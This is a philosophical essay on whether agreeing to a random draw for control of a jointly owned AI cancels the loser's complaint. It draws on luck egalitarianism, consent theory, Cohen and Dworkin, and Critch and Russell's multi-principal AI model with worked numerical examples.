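# Agreeing to a Draw for Control of a Shared AI: Does Consent Cancel the Loser's Complaint?

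## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A draw for control is a random procedure that decides whose aims a shared AI system will serve and guarantees the losers nothing. Several owners might turn to one when they cannot agree what their system should do and no compromise is worth much to any of them. People have long settled other disputes by drawing lots for an office or tossing a coin for an heirloom they cannot divide. The moral question is whether a party that agreed to the draw and then lost still has any legitimate complaint.

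Suppose two states, A and B, have each paid half the cost of a powerful AI and own it together. A wants it to run both economies for the fastest possible growth. B wants it to protect a settled way of life that fast growth would break up. After a year of failed talks, they sign an agreement to toss a coin. The AI will serve A's aims if the coin lands heads and B's if it lands tails. The loser suffers a total loss, meaning it keeps no share of what was at stake and no say over it. AI researchers call each state a principal, which is a person, company or state on whose behalf an AI acts. The toss leaves the AI with one principal instead of two.

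The coin lands heads. B protests that its citizens will now live, perhaps for generations, next to a machine that pursues ends they reject, only because of a coin toss. A replies that B agreed to the toss. B's envoys knew the odds when they signed, and B would have had full control of the AI if the coin had landed tails.

Most people will find that reply somewhat persuasive, but it is hard to say how much it proves, partly because it relies on several ideas.

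### Luck, consent, and the moment of judgement

One of these ideas is that bad luck a person chose to risk differs morally from bad luck she did not choose to risk. Knight (2013), in *Luck Egalitarianism*, traces the usual terms, option luck and brute luck, to a 1981 article by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Option luck is the outcome of a deliberate gamble whose risk the gambler should have foreseen and could have declined. Brute luck is the outcome of any risk that was not a deliberate gamble in this sense. Someone who buys shares that rise has good option luck, while someone who suddenly goes blind from a genetic condition has bad brute luck. Dworkin held that equality requires compensation in cases like the blindness but not for gamblers who lose, because he thought it fair that they bear their losses in return for the chance to gain.

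B's loss looks like option luck, since B saw the risk and could have refused to sign, but how much refusing would have helped depends on B's fallback, which is what B gets if there is no agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* describes a farmer who must choose between a 75% chance of losing a crop to cold weather and a 70% chance of losing it to a flood. He can avoid either risk by taking the other. Yet if he risks the cold and loses the crop, it would be odd to attribute the whole loss to his gamble, because the alternative would have ruined him nearly as often. The entry treats such a loss as mostly brute luck. More generally, it treats a piece of luck as a mixture of the two kinds that depends on how far the person could influence the expected value of the outcome. So B's signature alone doesn't settle which kind of luck B had. B's loss is close to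 pure option luck if the alternative to the toss was to leave the AI switched off and no one would have been much worse off, but B is more like the farmer if the alternative was a war that B would probably have lost.

To consent is to give others a permission they would otherwise lack. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes this kind of consent as releasing people from duties. To waive a claim or complaint is to give it up, and people ordinarily do this by consenting. Healey (2016), in *The Power of Consent*, notes that everyday morality and law both assume that people can waive rights by consenting, often without explaining in detail why consent should have this power.

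Consent has two limits that matter for the coin toss. First, it covers only some acts. A patient who agrees to an operation gives up her claim not to be cut but keeps her claim to a sober surgeon. Second, it releases someone only from duties owed to the person consenting. If A had promised a neighbouring country never to take sole control of the AI, B's consent would not release A from that promise. B also could not waive the objections of an absent party, someone whom the draw affects but who was never asked to agree.

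Some agreements do not bind at all. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), an entry by the political philosopher A. John Simmons, groups the conditions for binding consent into five kinds. The person must know the crucial facts, must intend to consent and thereby change the existing moral relations, and must be competent. She must also act voluntarily, which rules out coercion, exploitation and an unfair bargaining advantage. Finally, the content must be acceptable; most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let oneself be killed. B's envoys presumably understood the coin toss and meant to sign. Doubts are more likely to arise about voluntariness, if A came to the talks with the larger army, and about content, if no state may give up all say over a powerful AI on behalf of its citizens.

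Simmons also separates actual consent from hypothetical consent, the claim that a person would have agreed if asked. He accepts one version of hypothetical consent as a genuine appeal to consent, which covers people who would have agreed had they been able to, such as an injured man who is unconscious when doctors treat him. In his view, appeals to what a fully rational person would accept, or to what real people would have accepted under pressure to decide, are arguments that an arrangement is best or at least acceptable, whether or not anybody consented. So if A says that any sensible state would have taken the toss, that may be true and may matter, but it is a different argument from "you agreed", which is a claim about something B did.

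The last two terms, ex ante and ex post, concern timing. Judging a draw ex ante means judging it by people's prospects before it takes place, and judging it ex post means judging it by what they have afterwards. Before the toss, A and B each had an even chance of getting everything. Afterwards, one of them has everything. B judges the draw ex post and A judges it ex ante, which is one reason they talk past each other.

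The choice between the two standpoints causes trouble beyond coin tosses. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) sets out the difficulty for contractualism, the family of moral theories that test a rule by whether it can be justified to each person who must live under it. If people may object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policy becomes hard to justify, because most policies create risks and some of those risks come true. If only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how the theory's recommendations differ from those of adding up burdens and benefits. B's case raises the same difficulty. If losing is always enough for an objection, no draw could settle anything. If only prospects count, it is hard to see what could be wrong with a draw at even odds, however terrible losing would be.

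### Four complaints

A complaint, in the sense used here, is a moral objection that a person can press on her own behalf. A foreign newspaper can criticise the toss, but B can complain of it. B's protest could contain at least four different complaints, and they need separate answers. (The sorting is this text's own and not a standard one from the literature.)

B may complain simply that it lost, leaving its citizens worse off than A's though they did nothing to deserve it. B's agreement directly answers this complaint, since anyone who accepts a winner-takes-all toss accepts that one side will get nothing.

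B may complain that the draw was not run fairly. Perhaps A supplied a weighted coin, or A's official saw how it had landed before making the call. B agreed to a fair toss, not a rigged one, so B's consent does not answer this complaint. Suppose instead that the coin had a bias neither side knew about, so strong that it would always have landed heads. Both states had equal reason for hope when they signed, and nobody cheated, yet B never had a real chance. Whether that wrongs B depends on what makes a draw fair, which is disputed. A paper by Burgers, listed on the academic directory PhilPeople, examines and rejects four explanations of why lotteries are fair, which appeal to the value of holding a chance, the claimants' preferences, their actual consent, and what a lottery expresses. If it is right about consent, the signed agreement does not explain why a toss would be a fair way to choose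 between A and B.

B may also complain that A owed it better terms than this draw. An honest coin is no guarantee of decent terms, and a distinction in Butt (2012), in *Option luck, gambling, and fairness*, helps to show why. A bet can give both sides equal chances without being a fair bet in the statistician's sense. In that sense a bet is fair when the stake equals the average return:

w = p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂

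Here w is the stake, p is the probability of ending with x₁, and 1 − p is the probability of ending with x₂. In Butt's example of the mismatch, one player pays £100 if a coin lands heads and the other pays £200 if it lands tails, so the chances are equal but the bet is unfair. Conversely, a bet at odds of two to one that a die will show a one or a two is fair, although the person who makes it will usually lose. The two states staked equal shares, so their toss passes this test, at least if the AI's value to each state rises in proportion to that state's share of control. Had B paid for three quarters of the machine, an even toss would have been a bad bet for B, even with a fair coin.

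Even if the stakes are equal, B can still complain that A should have offered better terms, such as a guaranteed minimum for the loser, a veto over the most dangerous uses, or control for ten years followed by a new draw. A will reply that B was free to hold out for such terms and didn't. Even if that is true, it is a further question whether B, by accepting the offer, also gave up the objection that A owed B a better one. The answer may well depend on why A never made one.

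Finally, B may complain that A, the winner, is now misusing its power. Five years after the draw, for example, A might direct the AI to monitor B's citizens or sabotage B's attempts to build its own system. A can point out that, under the agreement, its aims govern the AI. B can reply that accepting the risk of losing the toss did not mean agreeing to this. Because the complaint is about A's conduct after the draw, B can make it while conceding that the coin was fair and the terms were good.

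An agreement may waive one of these complaints without waiving the others. B might have no valid complaint about losing the draw but still be right to object to its terms. B might also accept both the terms and the result, and object only once A misuses the AI.

### A just outcome and a silenced objection

"You agreed" can also support two different conclusions about the outcome. A may mean that the outcome is just, or only that B may not object to it. People often confuse the two, and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen devoted his last published essay on the subject to distinguishing them.

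According to Butt, Cohen calls an outcome legitimate when, roughly, nobody has a just grievance against it, and denies that a legitimate outcome has to be fair. In his simplest example, which involves no chance, the members of a group start with equal shares and all vote to give half of what each has to two particular members. No one has a just grievance against the result, because everyone voted for it. But the new distribution is not fair by the standard that made the equal shares fair.

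Cohen then imagines two people who are alike in every respect relevant to justice. Each has $100,000 and enjoys gambling. Each bets half of his money on a coin toss, so one ends with $150,000 and the other with $50,000. Cohen says the loser has no complaint because he agreed to the procedure. On this view, the toss does nothing to make it fair that one man now has three times as much as the other.

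How much the loser gives up depends on what it means to have no just grievance. Cohen admits that his definition is rough, but says it means at least that the loser cannot complain if nobody enforces a reversal of the outcome. On that minimal reading, the loser gives up rather little. B could still call the result unfair and ask A to share control as a matter of decency. It would lack only the standing to complain when nobody steps in to undo the toss. A presumably wants "you agreed" to rule out more than that.

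The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position, on which inequality after a fair lottery is bad even if everyone consented to the lottery, but it would be illegitimate for the state to force people back to equality. Williams (2013), in *How Gifts and Gambles Preserve Justice*, argues that choice can sometimes make an inequality just, whereas Cohen would allow only that it is legitimate. If Williams is right, a loser's agreement can sometimes make the resulting inequality both legitimate and just.

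The loser can also have a complaint about a result that some might call just. Suppose A's aims were better for everyone, including B's citizens, and A rigged the coin to win. Someone who judges outcomes by their content might call the result just, but B would still have a complaint because A cheated.

Cohen's unlucky gambler also goes home with $50,000, while B is left with no share and no say, so a verdict on his case may not apply to B's. Eight cases follow. The first is a worked example with two owners of one AI, used to examine why parties would accept a draw they may lose. Dworkin's gamblers then test whether choosing a risk makes the result just, two quarrymen and an explosion test what consent to a risk waives, and an uninsured driver tests whether a choice can justify losing everything. Lots in a lifeboat and dice in a cave test the effect of desperation, threats and withdrawal. A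 2018 drawing in Virginia tests how agreement to a draw holds up when control of a legislature depends on it. A vaccine that will kill some children tests what can be said to people who were never asked, and experiments on risk-taking test whether people actually hold losers to their gambles.

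## Two owners of one AI: why parties would accept a draw they may lose

The two states in the opening example agreed to toss a coin after a year of failed talks. Whether that was sensible depends on what alternatives they had. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) offer a model for comparing such alternatives exactly. A single AI acts for two principals who have different goals and different beliefs about what will happen. Before the AI starts work, the principals choose its policy, which is a complete rule for what it will do after anything it might observe. Critch and Russell look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that no other policy could improve on for one principal without doing worse for the other, with each principal judging by her own beliefs.

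The economist John Harsanyi had already proved what such policies look like for principals who share the same beliefs. The AI should maximise a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with weights that stay fixed. A utility is a number for how much a principal values an outcome. Critch and Russell use the example of a cake to show that fixed weights stop working when the principals disagree about the facts.

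### A bet on a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to see a cake. It can cut the cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but they disagree about what colour it will be. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

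They could have the robot halve the cake, which is worth a guaranteed 20 to each of them. Or they could have it give everything to Alice if the cake is red and everything to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from the second policy. Bob is equally sure it is green, so he also expects 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, even though each risks getting nothing.

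The extra 7 comes entirely from their disagreement. If Bob agreed with Alice about the colour, he would value the bet at 3 and insist on halving. Each of them must be more than two-thirds sure of winning to prefer the bet to a guaranteed 20, because 30 × 2/3 = 20.

Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own. Bob knows how confident Alice is, and he still expects green. This matters for consent because neither is hiding anything, and the only crucial fact either lacks is the colour of the cake.

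### How the weights move

The general result covers an AI that makes many observations and takes many actions. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights for which, at every step, it chooses an action that maximises

w₁ · P₁ · E₁ + w₂ · P₂ · E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are Alice's and Bob's starting weights, which add up to 1. P₁ is the probability, under Alice's original beliefs, of everything the AI has observed so far, given what it has done. E₁ is the utility Alice would now expect from the action, based on her own beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for Bob.

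The formula differs from Harsanyi's in two ways. First, the AI uses Alice's beliefs to work out what would be good for Alice and Bob's to work out what would be good for Bob, instead of using one set of beliefs for both. Second, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability of the observations under that person's beliefs, so influence over the AI shifts toward the principal who better predicted what was observed.

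Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5 and the robot sees a red cake. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9, so her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Bob gave it 0.1, so his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so we can divide both weights by their sum to get 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving the cake scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving Bob everything scores 0.1 × 30 = 3. The robot gives Alice the whole cake because that option scores highest.

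A robot with fixed weights could not carry out this bet. At equal weights, it would score halving at 20 and giving everything to either person at 15, so it would halve whatever the colour. Critch and Russell also check the other fixed weights and find that Bob always gets everything if Alice's weight is below one third, while Alice gets everything if it is above two thirds. Even when two options tie and the robot uses the colour to choose between them, at least one owner expects less than 27.

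Smaller disagreements shift the weights less, at least at first. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, a red cake would have moved the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still have halved it. But the weights are multiplied again with each observation. If the robot had made two independent observations before cutting, each of which Alice thought 60% likely and Bob 40%, her weight would have reached about 0.69 and Bob would have got nothing. Two owners with modestly different forecasts could therefore sign what looks like a compromise and later find that the AI serves only one of them.

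If Bob complains that Alice got the cake, she can answer only that he agreed, not that she earned it by being right. The proof can suggest that she did earn it, because it uses an imaginary weighted coin that lands before the AI starts. On one side, the world works as Alice believes and her utility is the correct one to pursue. On the other, the world works as Bob believes and his utility is the correct one. The AI cannot see the coin, so it treats each observation as evidence of how the coin landed. But Critch (2017), in an earlier version of the work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls this coin "merely a fiction". A red cake is evidence about cakes and gives nobody a reason to think better of Alice's aims.

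### An actual coin toss

The model allows an actual draw under a different assumption, which Critch and Russell call policy mixing. Before acting, the AI may choose one of several policies at random, with whatever probabilities the principals have set. Critch describes this as a "once and for all" decision, meaning that the AI follows the chosen policy for the rest of its existence. Since "serve only Alice" and "serve only Bob" are both policies, the principals may build in a draw for control.

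Critch and Russell assume that policies can be mixed because they need this for their proof, not because they recommend draws. A principal's expected utility from a mixture is the average of her expected utilities from the policies in it. Mixing therefore fills the gaps between the pairs of expected utilities that unmixed policies can achieve, producing a solid shape with straight edges. Because of this shape, Critch and Russell can find every Pareto-optimal policy by choosing weights.

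In the original cake example, Alice and Bob would both turn down a coin toss for the whole cake. An even toss is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 to each of them, while halving the cake is worth 20. They disagree about the colour but not about the coin, so neither can expect to gain from the toss at the other's expense.

Changing Critch and Russell's example in two ways makes an even toss better than halving the cake. Half a cake is now worth 10 instead of 20, and Alice and Bob agree about the colour. If they disagreed, both would still prefer the bet, worth 27 to each, to an even toss. The toss is still worth 15 to each, so it now beats halving. An even toss is better whenever half of a thing is worth less than half of its full value. Half a cake is usually worth more than that, because the first slice pleases most, but half the control of a powerful AI may be worth less. State B wants to protect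 a settled way of life, and an AI that pursued fast growth on alternate days would break that life up almost as surely as one that pursued growth every day. State A might find that half-speed growth leaves it behind its rivals. If both states see it this way, each can reasonably prefer an even chance of full control to a compromise that achieves neither aim.

The toss makes sense only if the states are right that no better compromise exists. An even split is only one way to share an AI, and they could also divide its services by territory or subject, or take turns controlling it for a decade at a time. If any scheme they could actually agree on were worth more than 15 to both, both would do better to choose it over the toss.

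Pareto-optimality also does not determine the odds. If half a cake is worth 10, the players agree about the colour and their weights are equal, an even toss scores 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 15. A draw that Alice wins nine times in ten also scores 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 3 = 15, and so does giving her the whole cake. All three are Pareto-optimal, because no policy here is worth more than 30 to the two of them together, so any change that helped Bob would make Alice worse off. Critch acknowledges this limitation, pointing out that maximising one player's utility with no regard for the other is Pareto-optimal too, and that nobody would expect two nations to agree on it. Even odds would have to come from bargaining or a sense of fairness, neither of which is in the model.

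### What each side gets without a deal

Bargaining depends on each player's fallback, which is what she gets if there is no deal. Critch lists the fallback among his theorem's omissions, and a Pareto-optimal policy may give a player less than hers. In the AI case, he and Russell have in mind two nations that cannot agree on a policy for a joint system. The nations may instead build separate systems and race each other, which leaves each less time to make its own system safe. Critch and Russell write that under such conditions "everyone loses". Critch's main motive for the research was to avert such races.

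Suppose, again as an illustration, that racing is worth 5 to each side. Each option then has the following value to each party.

| | Halving | Even toss for the whole | No deal (racing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half is worth 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Half is worth 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The toss beats racing in both rows. So even where halving would be better for both, two parties will accept a toss if halving is unavailable. Halving may be unavailable because engineers cannot build a system that divides its efforts reliably, because neither side trusts the other to leave its half alone, or because A has refused to discuss it, hoping to win the whole system.

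B's signature is evidence that B thought the toss was better than the other options on offer. If nobody offered halving, the signature is not evidence that the toss was better than halving, nor is it evidence that the odds were decent. Winning is worth 30 to B and racing is worth 5, so B does better to accept any chance of winning above one in six, because 30 × 1/6 = 5. If A proposed a draw that B would win one time in five, B would expect 6 from it and A would expect 24. B would have reason to sign if it thought A would not improve the offer, and A could later truthfully say that B had agreed because the draw left B better off than no deal.

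Parties can also lie about their fallbacks. Critch notes that Alice may exaggerate how well she would do without an agreement in order to get a higher weight. If B wrongly believes that A would do well in a race, B may settle for worse odds than it could have had. Whether a terrible fallback makes the agreement less than voluntary is a separate question, which belongs with the discussion of the lifeboat and the cave.

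### They cannot both be right

In the earlier bet on the colour, each side expected 27. An outsider judging whether the bet is a good idea needs some probability, q, that the cake is red. Alice's expected utility is then 30q and Bob's is 30(1 − q), which add up to 30 for every value of q. Halving gives them 20 each, or 40 in total, so no value of q makes the bet better for both. Alice does better by betting only if q is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. Between those values, the bet is worse than halving for both of them.

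So at least one of them is mistaken to prefer the bet, but the colour of the cake will not prove which. If it comes out red, Bob may say, perhaps correctly, that he always allowed a 10% chance of red and that this was the one time in ten. The policy rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual colour, so "Give the cake to whoever was right" describes it only loosely.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement of this kind spurious unanimity, because people share a preference but for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to let an outside organisation build a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Everyone wants the bridge. Some citizens expect goods and people from next door to pour in and sweep away the old way of life, and they look forward to the change. Others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to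 add only a little convenience, because they think the neighbour's businessmen will never bother with such a small place. Mongin claims that the organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to build.

His formal example has the same structure as the cake bet. The cake can go either to whoever expected its colour or to whoever did not. Alice and Bob both value the first option at 27 and the second at 3, so they agree that the first is better, but each rejects both of the other's reasons. Alice thinks that the cake is probably red and that it would be good for her to have it, while Bob thinks that it is probably green and that it would be good for him to have it.

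Mongin asks what an impartial observer, such as a mediator, should conclude about the bet. The mediator needs reasons to endorse it, and in his view people's preference for something is not itself a reason. She can rely only on the reasons behind their preferences. Here those reasons conflict, so she has no basis for endorsing or opposing the bet unless she takes a side on the colour of the cake. Mongin's argument does not assume that anyone is irrational. His citizens, like Alice and Bob, reason correctly from what they believe.

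This is an objection to defending the bet on the ground that both parties expected to gain by it. It is much less clearly an objection to the claim that Bob agreed. Mongin separates the principle that a shared preference should guide society from the principle that people may make their own collective decisions. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably some trouble for the second, but not enough to call it into question. Alice cannot tell Bob that the bet was good for both of them, because by any single estimate of the odds it wasn't, but she can still tell him that he agreed to it, even if agreeing was foolish.

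A coin toss for control is easier to defend than the bet, and a test by three economic theorists shows why. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) accept that people with different beliefs often have good reason to trade, and they want to rule out only trades that depend on the difference. In their example of a bad trade, Ann and Bill have a dollar each and bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third. In their example of a good trade, a computer scientist needs $1 million for a start-up that would make $10 million if it worked. She puts the chance of success at 90%. Her investor puts it at 30% but is willing to bear the risk for half of the profit. Their beliefs are further apart than Ann's and Bill's, yet the deal would make sense for both even if the investor also put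 the chance at 90%.

Gilboa and colleagues propose a test with two parts. Everyone whom the change affects must prefer it given their own beliefs. There must also be at least one shared set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it, though nobody has to actually hold those probabilities. They imagine a regulator who asks the parties to a large financial deal for one shared belief that would justify the deal for each of them. A mediator between two owners of an AI could ask the owners for the same thing without having to find out what either side believes.

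The cake bet fails the second part when the alternative is halving, since no value of q satisfies both owners. It passes when the fallback is worth 5, because any q between one sixth and five sixths gives each owner more than 5. An even coin toss also passes when half a cake is worth 10, because everyone accepts that the coin is fair and both owners expect 15. So parties can have a sound joint reason to draw for control when compromise is worth little to them, or when the alternative is a race. They don't have one if their only reason to draw is that they disagree about the future, because each is then counting on the other to be wrong.

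Mongin would judge the toss more harshly. He argues that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody disagrees about the facts. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and bring convenience to the poor. One group wants the old life gone and puts up with the convenience, the other regrets the loss but thinks the convenience worth it, and both vote to build. The two states' coin toss is similar. A wants the toss for the chance that A will rule the AI and puts up with the chance that B will, and B wants it for the opposite reason. But the same could be said of almost any bargain between people with opposed aims, and calling them all spurious would leave very few agreements that count in favour of anything. Gilboa and colleagues offer a more useful test here. They accept deals between people who want different things, since they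 hold that tastes cannot be mistaken, and object only when a deal depends on the parties believing different things.

Their test can be too easy to pass. Suppose someone points out that the cake might be blue, in which case the contract would have the robot order a second cake so that each gets a whole one. Alice and Bob both think this is impossible, but the bet now passes, because both would prefer the contract to halving if they shared the belief that blue was nearly certain. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their definition therefore requires care about which possibilities to include. For a contract covering decades of an AI's operation, the parties could surely think of some wonderful outcome that would justify almost anything. The test can also be too strict. Gilboa and Samuelson say in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that it may be too narrow for parties who are not Bayesian,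 meaning roughly that they do not have one definite probability for each possibility. Governments guessing at the effects of a new kind of machine may well be in that position.

Another, blunter reply is that people may bet on their own beliefs. If Alice is entitled to her taste in cake, she is also entitled to her opinion about its colour, and nobody should stop her from betting on it. Gilboa and colleagues attribute this reply to an imagined critic and reject it. They argue that someone who acts as if he knew a fact cannot defend himself by saying that there is no disputing taste, when events will soon show whether he was wrong. They add that the reply is hopeless for institutions that manage other people's money. A pension fund could hardly excuse poor returns by saying that it had chosen to hold an unusually optimistic belief on its members' behalf.

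As a point about what adults may do with their own property, the critic's reply seems right, and nothing about the no-betting test refutes it. Alice and Bob may bet their cake. But the right to make a bet is a different matter from the bet's being a good one, and it belongs to people who will bear the loss themselves. The two states look more like the pension fund. B's envoys would be staking their citizens' future on a forecast, and most of those citizens never signed anything. (What anyone can say to people outside the agreement is the subject of the vaccine case.)

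Alice and Bob might also do better to share what they know before they sign. Mongin gives an example of why. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back, and each happens to draw a white one. Someone asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Each thinks the other probably drew black, which would make the total one, so each says odd. An observer who hears both answers, and who knows that nobody would say odd after drawing black, can work out that the total is two. The two people agree on the wrong answer, and either would have changed hers on hearing the other's.

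The model excludes such cases by assuming that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them. This assumption will often be false in real negotiations. Critch suggests that a player who knows the other has seen something relevant might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. If Alice had looked through the oven door before the bet and kept quiet about it, Bob could object that she was not taking the same gamble. That would be a complaint about how the bet was made, and his agreement would be a weak answer to it.

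### When one side has lost

Critch and Russell think that contracts with explicit bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. The model does not explain why they would. Its principals choose a policy at the start and then have nothing more to do. Critch and Russell recognise that real principals usually go on living in the world where the AI operates, but they leave the case in which principals keep some control over the AI to future work.

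In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell examined how the arrangement would look to the losing side while the AI was still at work. They built a simple AI for two principals and placed it on a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants the AI to reach one goal and believes its moves always succeed. Principal 2 wants it to reach another goal and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 20% chance of sending the AI the wrong way.

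In one run the ice was not slippery. The AI set off towards Principal 2's goal, but each successful step supported Principal 1's beliefs, and after eight in a row it turned and headed for Principal 1's goal. The theorem multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what happened. Principal 1 gave eight successes a probability of 1 and Principal 2 gave them 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 0.17, so weights that began equal would by then be about 0.86 and 0.14. In another run the ice was slippery and the AI's first move went wrong. Principal 1 had held that this could not happen, so his weight fell to zero at once and the AI went to Principal 2's goal.

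Desai and colleagues then estimated what the losing principal would expect from the rest of each run. At each point on the AI's path, they ran 100 simulations in a world that worked as the loser believed. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the AI turned, then fell sharply. Principal 1's collapsed after the first slip. The principals in the experiment were only sets of beliefs and goals and could not quit, so the result is evidence of a motive to leave, but not of how often real parties would act on it. Desai and colleagues write that parties in this position might want to end their cooperation.

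The cake example shows the worry if each owner can still take the fallback of 5 after the robot has seen the cake. Bob signs before the robot looks because the contract gives him an expected 27, which is more than 5. If the cake turns out to be red, he gets 0 by keeping the contract and 5 by breaking it. Self-interest now gives him a reason to break it, so if Alice wants him to keep it, she has to appeal to something else, most obviously that he gave his word.

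## Dworkin's gamblers: does a chosen risk make the result just?

Bob's promise may oblige him to keep the bargain even if it leaves him with less than a fair share. Dworkin went further in "Equality of Resources" (1981, reprinted in his book *Sovereign Virtue*, 2000). He argued that when people start as equals and some of them choose to gamble, as Bob did, equality does not require anyone to compensate the losers. If he was right, and if his argument covers a draw for control, A could tell B that the result of their coin toss was both agreed and just.

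### The island and the bets

Dworkin imagines castaways on an island where nobody owns anything. They divide it by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. Knight explains in his survey of luck egalitarianism that Dworkin treats the division as equal only if nobody would swap his whole bundle for anyone else's, which is called the envy test. The bundles can differ. A lecturer at Pomona College gives the example of a tiny Manhattan apartment that could equal a large Wyoming ranch, because the price of each depends on how much other people want it.

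Suppose three castaways leave the auction with equal shares. Clare keeps hers. Wes and Lena enjoy gambling, so each bets half a share against the other on a coin toss, and Wes wins. Clare now has less than Wes, but she could have gambled and preferred not to. Lena has less than Clare, but she took a risk that Clare turned down. In both comparisons, people have different amounts because they chose differently.

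Wes and Lena made the same choice, so Dworkin needs another argument for letting Wes keep his winnings. He would say that Lena wanted a life with some chance of a large gain, which nobody can have without some chance of a loss, so it is fair that she bore the risk of losing. If winners had to share with losers, betting would be pointless and people would stop. Wes and Lena could then not have the life they both preferred, while Clare could still live as she liked. *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism* (Knight, 2021) quotes Dworkin's comparison of gamblers under such a rule to a castaway who hates both plovers' eggs and claret and finds that the auctioneer is selling only bundles of the two.

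The argument requires that the gamblers had equal shares beforehand and could foresee the risk and decline it. Dworkin also relies on the gamblers having wanted the risk, which his definition of option luck leaves out. People who bet only because every other use of their share was worse would not miss a life of gambling if it were abolished.

Insurance extends the argument to disasters that nobody would call a bet. Dworkin regarded the decision to buy or refuse insurance as a calculated gamble, and so as a link between brute luck and option luck. The Pomona College lecturer gives the example of a person who spends the money for earthquake insurance on a trip. Suppose Lena does this, while Clare, who faces the same danger, buys a policy. An earthquake then flattens both their houses. The earthquake is bad brute luck for both of them, but only Clare can rebuild, because Lena chose the trip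 over insurance.

Nobody can buy insurance against a disability they were born with. For these disabilities, Dworkin would work out how much cover people would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk, collect the premiums as taxes and pay the benefits to people with the disability. The lecturer mentions the obvious worry that someone who never had the chance to buy a policy has not exercised any option, so it is hard to see how an imaginary policy could turn her brute luck into option luck.

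### Just, or only beyond complaint

Under Cohen's distinction, Wes's win is legitimate but not fair, and the difference could matter in practice. Butt reports Cohen's suggestion that people might have less right to leave their heirs gambling winnings than earnings, and that a state might have better grounds for taxing the winnings. If the result of the bet were fully just, the fact that Wes won the money on a coin toss would not by itself be a reason to treat it differently.

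Williams takes the contrary view, that the result can also be just. One way to support it is to argue that if Lena's share from the auction was really hers, she was free to eat it, give it away or stake it. If someone had to restore equality after every gift and bet, the castaways would have received something more like a loan.

Cohen can accept all of this about Lena's freedom and still deny that using it makes the outcome fair, as he did with the group that voted to enrich two of its members. So the dispute is partly about whether fairness depends only on how people's holdings compare, or also on how they came to have them. If only the comparison matters, a gamble between equals will always upset a fair distribution. If history also matters, Dworkin's defenders have to explain what in this bet's history makes it fair for Wes to have three times as much as Lena.

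### Two people who made the same choice

The gamblers made the same choices, so their choices alone can't make the unequal result just. Butt makes this difficulty precise with the principle that an inequality is fair only if it results from some morally relevant difference between the people concerned. The principle is fairly lenient, since the inequality need not be proportional to the difference. An investor who backs an expedition to salvage a sunken ship may end up vastly richer than someone who declined to invest, and a defender of Dworkin can call that fair because only the investor took a risk.

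Butt says that people who expose themselves to the same amount of risk belong to the same "luck cohort". The investor and the person who declined belong to different cohorts, as do Wes and Clare. Wes and Lena belong to the same cohort and differ only in what they called. Butt removes that difference by having both call tails, after they agree that a third party will break any tie by drawing lots. They have then done exactly the same thing, but one still ends up with three times as much as the other.

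Lena's taste for risk may explain why she bet, but it cannot explain why she has less than Wes, who has the same taste. As Fleurbaey (2007) points out in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, people can like gambling, but few like losing. Lena also had no control over the coin. Fleurbaey therefore thinks that nobody should ever be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky, though he allows that people may be responsible for their willingness to take risks.

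The legal scholar Daniel Markovits, whom Knight quotes, offers a better answer. He concedes that the gap between two gamblers does not come from any difference in their choices, but says it expresses those choices. Wes and Lena each intended for one of them to come out ahead. Canceling the result would cancel the terms they had chosen for dealing with each other.

Wes and Lena's shared choice explains why there is a gap between them at all, but only the coin explains why Lena is the one worse off. How a coin lands is not a moral reason for anything, and under Butt's principle that is enough to make the outcome unfair.

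The principle may be too strict, however. Suppose two sisters with equal claims to an heirloom toss a coin for it. No morally relevant difference between them explains why one has it and the other doesn't, yet few people would call the result unfair. The inequality seems excusable because the sisters could have stayed equal only by selling the heirloom or leaving it to neither of them. Wes and Lena have no such excuse, because they already had equal shares and could have kept them. Only their agreement could excuse the inequality between them, and Cohen seems about right that it deprives Lena of a grievance without making the shares fair. A draw for control looks more like the heirloom case, at least if half the control of an AI is worth much less than half as much as full control.

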